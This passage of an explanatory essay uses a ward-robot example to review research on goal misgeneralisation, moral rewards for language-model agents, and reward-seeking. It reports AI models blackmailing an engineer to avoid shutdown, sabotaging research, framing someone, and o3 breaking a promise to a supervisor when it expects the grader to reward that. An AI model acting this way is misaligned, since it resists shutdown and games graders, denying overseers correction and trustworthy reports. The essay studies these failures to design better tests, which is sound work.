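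The nurses would approve or reject the robot, name the norm they thought it had learned, and try to correct any fault. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, when nurses reject a sound robot. Suppose that without an explanation, 40% of nurses reject the faulty robot and 20% reject the sound one, and that with an explanation, 80% and 60% do. The explanation has doubled the number of faulty robots caught, but rejections of both robots have risen by 40 percentage points, so it may only have made the nurses more suspicious. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of faulty robots caught, the study would need about 40 nurses with the faulty robot in each group.

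Another group of nurses should get the faulty robot with an explanation that names patients as the reason for stopping. Comparing their approvals with those of nurses who saw no explanation would show how much false reassurance an unfaithful explanation gives. All the nurses should have other work during the test, because an explanation that reveals the gown's role only to someone giving it their full attention would be of little use on a ward.

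## Whether the learned norm holds in new situations and new teams

Moving the robot to a new ward is the most direct way to find out whether it learned the nurse's norm or only a habit that matched the norm on the original ward. If it freezes there, the staff will notice and stop using it. But if it drives smoothly and gives way only to people in gowns, nobody will notice the failure until it meets a patient in ordinary clothes. This second failure is goal misgeneralisation, which the cheese-seeking maze network also showed.

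### A coin at the end of every level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

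Their scores alone would not have revealed this, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident and can seem to have partly learned the goal. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent therefore gained only 3.63 percentage points out of a possible 44.5, and even that gain may only reflect its skill at staying alive. Similarly, if a ward robot avoids hitting 60% of patients in ordinary clothes, the hospital should check how many of them would have stepped aside anyway.

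A little variety in training helped a great deal with the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues widened the area in which the cheese could appear, the agent kept using the top right corner as a guide until the area was quite large. So nobody can say in advance how many patients in ordinary clothes a robot has to meet in training.

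In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training reward, which never distinguished colour from shape. A third task rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering keys was nearly always worthwhile. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A robot could similarly learn to slow down near patients because slowing down usually came before approval, and then move slowly behind a patient who wants it to pass.

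The CoinRun agent also had two parts that had learned different things. The critic estimated future reward, and the actor chose the moves. The critic's estimate was highest beside the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic rated highest. An engineer who read the critic's estimates would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, when it was just moving right. Value estimates alone can therefore mislead anyone trying to learn a robot's norm.

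To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the policy is only a set of fixed reactions, averaged over the possible sets. A policy has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new setting and

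p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

On a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random after starting from an unfamiliar square. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, which have too many possible goals to average over.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

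None of these tasks involves a moral norm. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model on two moral norms. They wrote the norms directly into the reward function instead of asking people for feedback, so we know what the training was meant to teach.

Their model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. With r_M as the model's points and r_O as its opponent's, the researchers compared four rewards:

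- Game: r_M
- Deontological: −3 if the model defects against an opponent who cooperated on the previous move, and 0 otherwise
- Utilitarian: r_M + r_O
- Combined: r_M, minus 3 if the model defects against an opponent who cooperated on the previous move

Any answer other than the two permitted moves carried a 6-point penalty. The table shows the rewards when the opponent repeats its previous move.

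| Opponent | Model | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, which is small enough to run on a personal device. The prompt contained the points table, each player's last move, and an instruction to choose the move that would achieve the highest score. It labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model couldn't rely on training data about the game. In the main experiments the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

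After 1,000 rounds of training, the model trained on the game reward defected. The model trained on the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator. It also came to cooperate in general, although its reward was 0 for either response to a defector. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often but learned not to defect against a cooperator.

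The researchers also tried to undo a selfish strategy. They trained models on the game reward for 500 rounds and then on one of the two moral rewards for another 500. During training, these models became more cooperative, but not as much as models that had received a moral reward from the start. The two groups played similarly in later tests.

### What carried over to other games

Tennant and colleagues then renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" and had the models play the original game and four new ones with different points tables, against an opponent that moved at random. The deontological models still almost never defected after the opponent had cooperated. They mostly defected after it had defected, so they were responding to the opponent's moves rather than repeating one move.

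The utilitarian models cooperated nearly every time, whatever the game. Whether that counts as utilitarian depends on the points table. If the opponent picks each move half the time, the average total for both players is:

| Game | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 |

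In the first four games, a model that always cooperates does as well as one that works out the best total, so good results can't distinguish the two. Only the defective coordination game can, because each player gets 4 points if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. The utilitarian models still cooperated in that game. They had learned to cooperate, which coincided with following the utilitarian norm in the training game, just as wearing a gown coincided with being a patient on the ward. Tennant and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that the models may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account.

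The models' behaviour also depended on the names of the moves. It changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, because the models had associated the strategy with those names. Using new names avoided this problem, but the cooperative move, "action3", still had a lower number than the other move, "action4", so a model that had learned to favour the lower number would also have passed. When a prompt used the old names without a points table, the trained models tended to choose moves in a pattern familiar from training, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another player's move. The researchers consider this consistent with the values the models had learned, but it looks more like a habit attached to the words, because without a points table neither action is kinder than the other.

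*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games are too similar to the training game to prove that a moral framework has generalised. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, not the reasoning that led to it.

*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer to situations that differ more from training. After training on purely numerical games with no moral language, a model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only with repeated public goods games, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and not with pairwise games of reciprocity, a family that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The games also had to be about as complex as the model could handle. For a ward robot, this suggests that practice in a group may teach more than practice with one partner, although the evidence comes from games between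 programs.

A norm can be written as a formula when a program can tell whether an opponent cooperated, but the nurse's norm has no such formula. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) propose combining predefined moral rewards with reward models learned from people.

### Advice to others and practice for the test

Developers of larger language models face the same question about transfer. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 model sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model worked by itself with tools such as email.

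The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, keeping only responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. They then tried the same kind of dilemma with responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice. To get these responses, they added instructions during generation and removed the instructions before training. In a third, quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

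| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good actions only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good conduct in nearly identical situations had surprisingly little effect. The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used about 1/28 as much text, although it never showed the model itself resisting temptation.

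The models differed more on a separate, automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test without a corresponding improvement elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier production model, was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

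The content of the explanations mattered more than the advice setting. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, training on the advice reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%. The explanations were addressed to the user, and the training did not use the model's private reasoning.

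Other training without any test-like examples also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also made a small change to chats that contained harmful requests, adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need and making the background instructions more varied. Models trained on these chats improved faster on the dilemmas.

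But the good conduct depended partly on the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in the dilemmas when the AI in the story was called something other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A hospital that renamed its robot would want to know whether the robot's good behavior depended on the old name.

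What a model learns from examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could learn different values if the earlier documents differed. Developers can therefore use such documents to supply the reasons that the examples leave open.

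It is unclear how widely such results hold. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved models on a broad range of tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their artificial data was not good enough to improve those models and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

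### Pleasing the grader

Patients' clothes vary from ward to ward, but somebody grades the robot throughout training, so it could learn to do whatever earns approval. As long as the nurse approves of the right things, such a robot would behave exactly like one that had learned her norm.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

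A model's written reasoning may leave such beliefs out, and the model may distrust claims in a prompt. The researchers therefore changed the beliefs themselves by further training on invented articles and textbooks that presented something as fact. They made two copies of each model. One read that graders reward a feature f of computer code while users prefer its opposite, and the other read the reverse. The measure is

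grader gap = rate of f when the grader likes it and users don't − rate of f when users like it and the grader doesn't

Suppose f is a compact way of writing loops. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would score about 0, and one that followed its users would score below 0. The test requires the grader's and users' preferences to conflict, because a model told only that graders like compact loops might write more of them after inferring that users like them too, or merely because the text mentioned them.

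The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed small. The method also passed two checks. In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, the gap rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. When the researchers trained models to flatter a particular party, the method correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

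They then tested honesty in the same way. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Some copies had been given text saying that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had been given text with the two preferences swapped. The early version of o3 behaved similarly in both cases. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. An evaluator who tested only the copy that expected rewards for honesty would have learned little from its good conduct about how it would behave under another grader.

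The finding may not apply to all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not see the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both results can be right, since o3 and Olmo 3 were trained differently. They suggest measuring the tendency in each model instead of assuming it.

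### Why variety may not be enough

The coin experiments and the work on Claude both support varied training. However, *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough diversity can make it dominate by the end.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 training encounters, all on one ward. The rules "stop for gowns", "stop for people" and "do what the grader likes" can each earn approval 1,000 times. If the encounters are instead spread evenly across ten wards where patients dress differently, the gown rule may work on only one ward and earn approval 100 times, while the other two still work 1,000 times. The variety removes the gown problem, but it doesn't make the robot more likely to learn the nurse's norm than to learn to please her.

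If the wards also have different norms, training across them may even favour a robot that has learned to please the local grader over one that has learned the intended norm. Pleasing the grader earns approval in every ward, but a fixed rule about overtaking patients earns it only where the staff share that rule. To distinguish the two robots, the training would have to include cases where the grader is mistaken or absent and there is another way to establish what the robot should have done.

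Nobody yet knows how strong this pressure is in practice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, to quantify arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in an environment that encouraged it.

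### New teammates

None of these experiments included a human teammate. The CoinRun agent played alone. The language models in the prisoner's dilemma played against simple programs or another model, Claude's dilemmas were fictional, and o3's graders and users existed only in documents. The results show how a norm can fail in a new situation, but not whether it would hold with new human teammates.

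The games show that the training partner can affect what a model learns. When Tennant and colleagues trained two language models against each other instead of against tit-for-tat, the models with the utilitarian and combined rewards defected slightly more. Tit-for-tat gives unusually clear feedback because it answers every defection with a defection on the next move. A tired colleague who lets rudeness pass gives a robot much less feedback to learn from.

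A team can also do well when its members rarely have to cooperate. Suppose a porter and a robot make 40 deliveries in a shift. Each works alone on 38 of them, and the other two involve a handover, where one has to wait for the other or make room. Even if the robot behaves badly in both handovers, the team has a good shift. On a new ward where half the deliveries need a handover, the same robot would be a nuisance. The number of deliveries doesn't predict this, but the share in which one member's action depended on the other's would have shown how little cooperation anyone had observed. In the cooking studies described earlier, a high score is likewise weaker evidence of cooperation in the kitchen where players could work alone than in the one with a barrier.

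Responsibility can also change with the size of a team. Suppose a robot working alone calls the nurse for 90% of the patients who need help. A second robot joins it, and each now calls for only 60% of them because the other might call. If they decide independently, neither calls for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the patients, compared with 10% before. Each robot may have passed every test by itself, so a hospital that plans to use several should test them together, with the staff who will work alongside them, and record who acted in each case as well as whether anybody did.

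### Telling a norm from a habit

As in training, only situations where the norm and a suspected habit require different actions can separate the two. On the ward, an engineer might suspect that the robot gives way to people, gives way to gowns, stops for anything in its path, or does whatever the person watching will approve of. Four encounters would give these results:

| Encounter | People | Gowns | Anything | Approval |
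|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in a gown, nurse watching | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Patient in ordinary clothes, nurse watching | Stop | Drive on | Stop | Stop |
| Light curtain across the corridor, nurse watching | Drive on | Drive on | Stop | Drive on |
| Patient in ordinary clothes, nobody watching | Stop | Drive on | Stop | Drive on |

Only the first encounter occurred in the robot's training. Each of the others rules out at least one habit, and the last two are both needed to leave "people" as the only explanation. The curtain is easy to forget because safety testers tend to look for occasions when a robot should have stopped, and a robot that stops for everything would pass all of those tests.

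The last encounter is the hardest to stage because a camera in the corridor or an unusually tidy test course may lead the robot to expect a grade even when no nurse is in sight. For robots that run on language models, engineers could directly change what the robot believes about graders and nurses, as Højmark and colleagues did, by training one copy on documents stating that graders reward speed while nurses want patience, and another on documents stating the reverse. Both copies should treat patients the same way. Engineers can also rename the robot or swap the words for its actions to test whether its behavior depends on a name or a label. To check that the behavior doesn't depend on one teacher, they can replace the nurse with a colleague who holds the same norm but has different habits.

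If engineers add every failed encounter to the robot's training, the robot will pass those encounters, but the results will no longer be evidence about encounters it has not practised. Some tests therefore have to stay out of training permanently, including a few that look nothing like the cases the robot got wrong.
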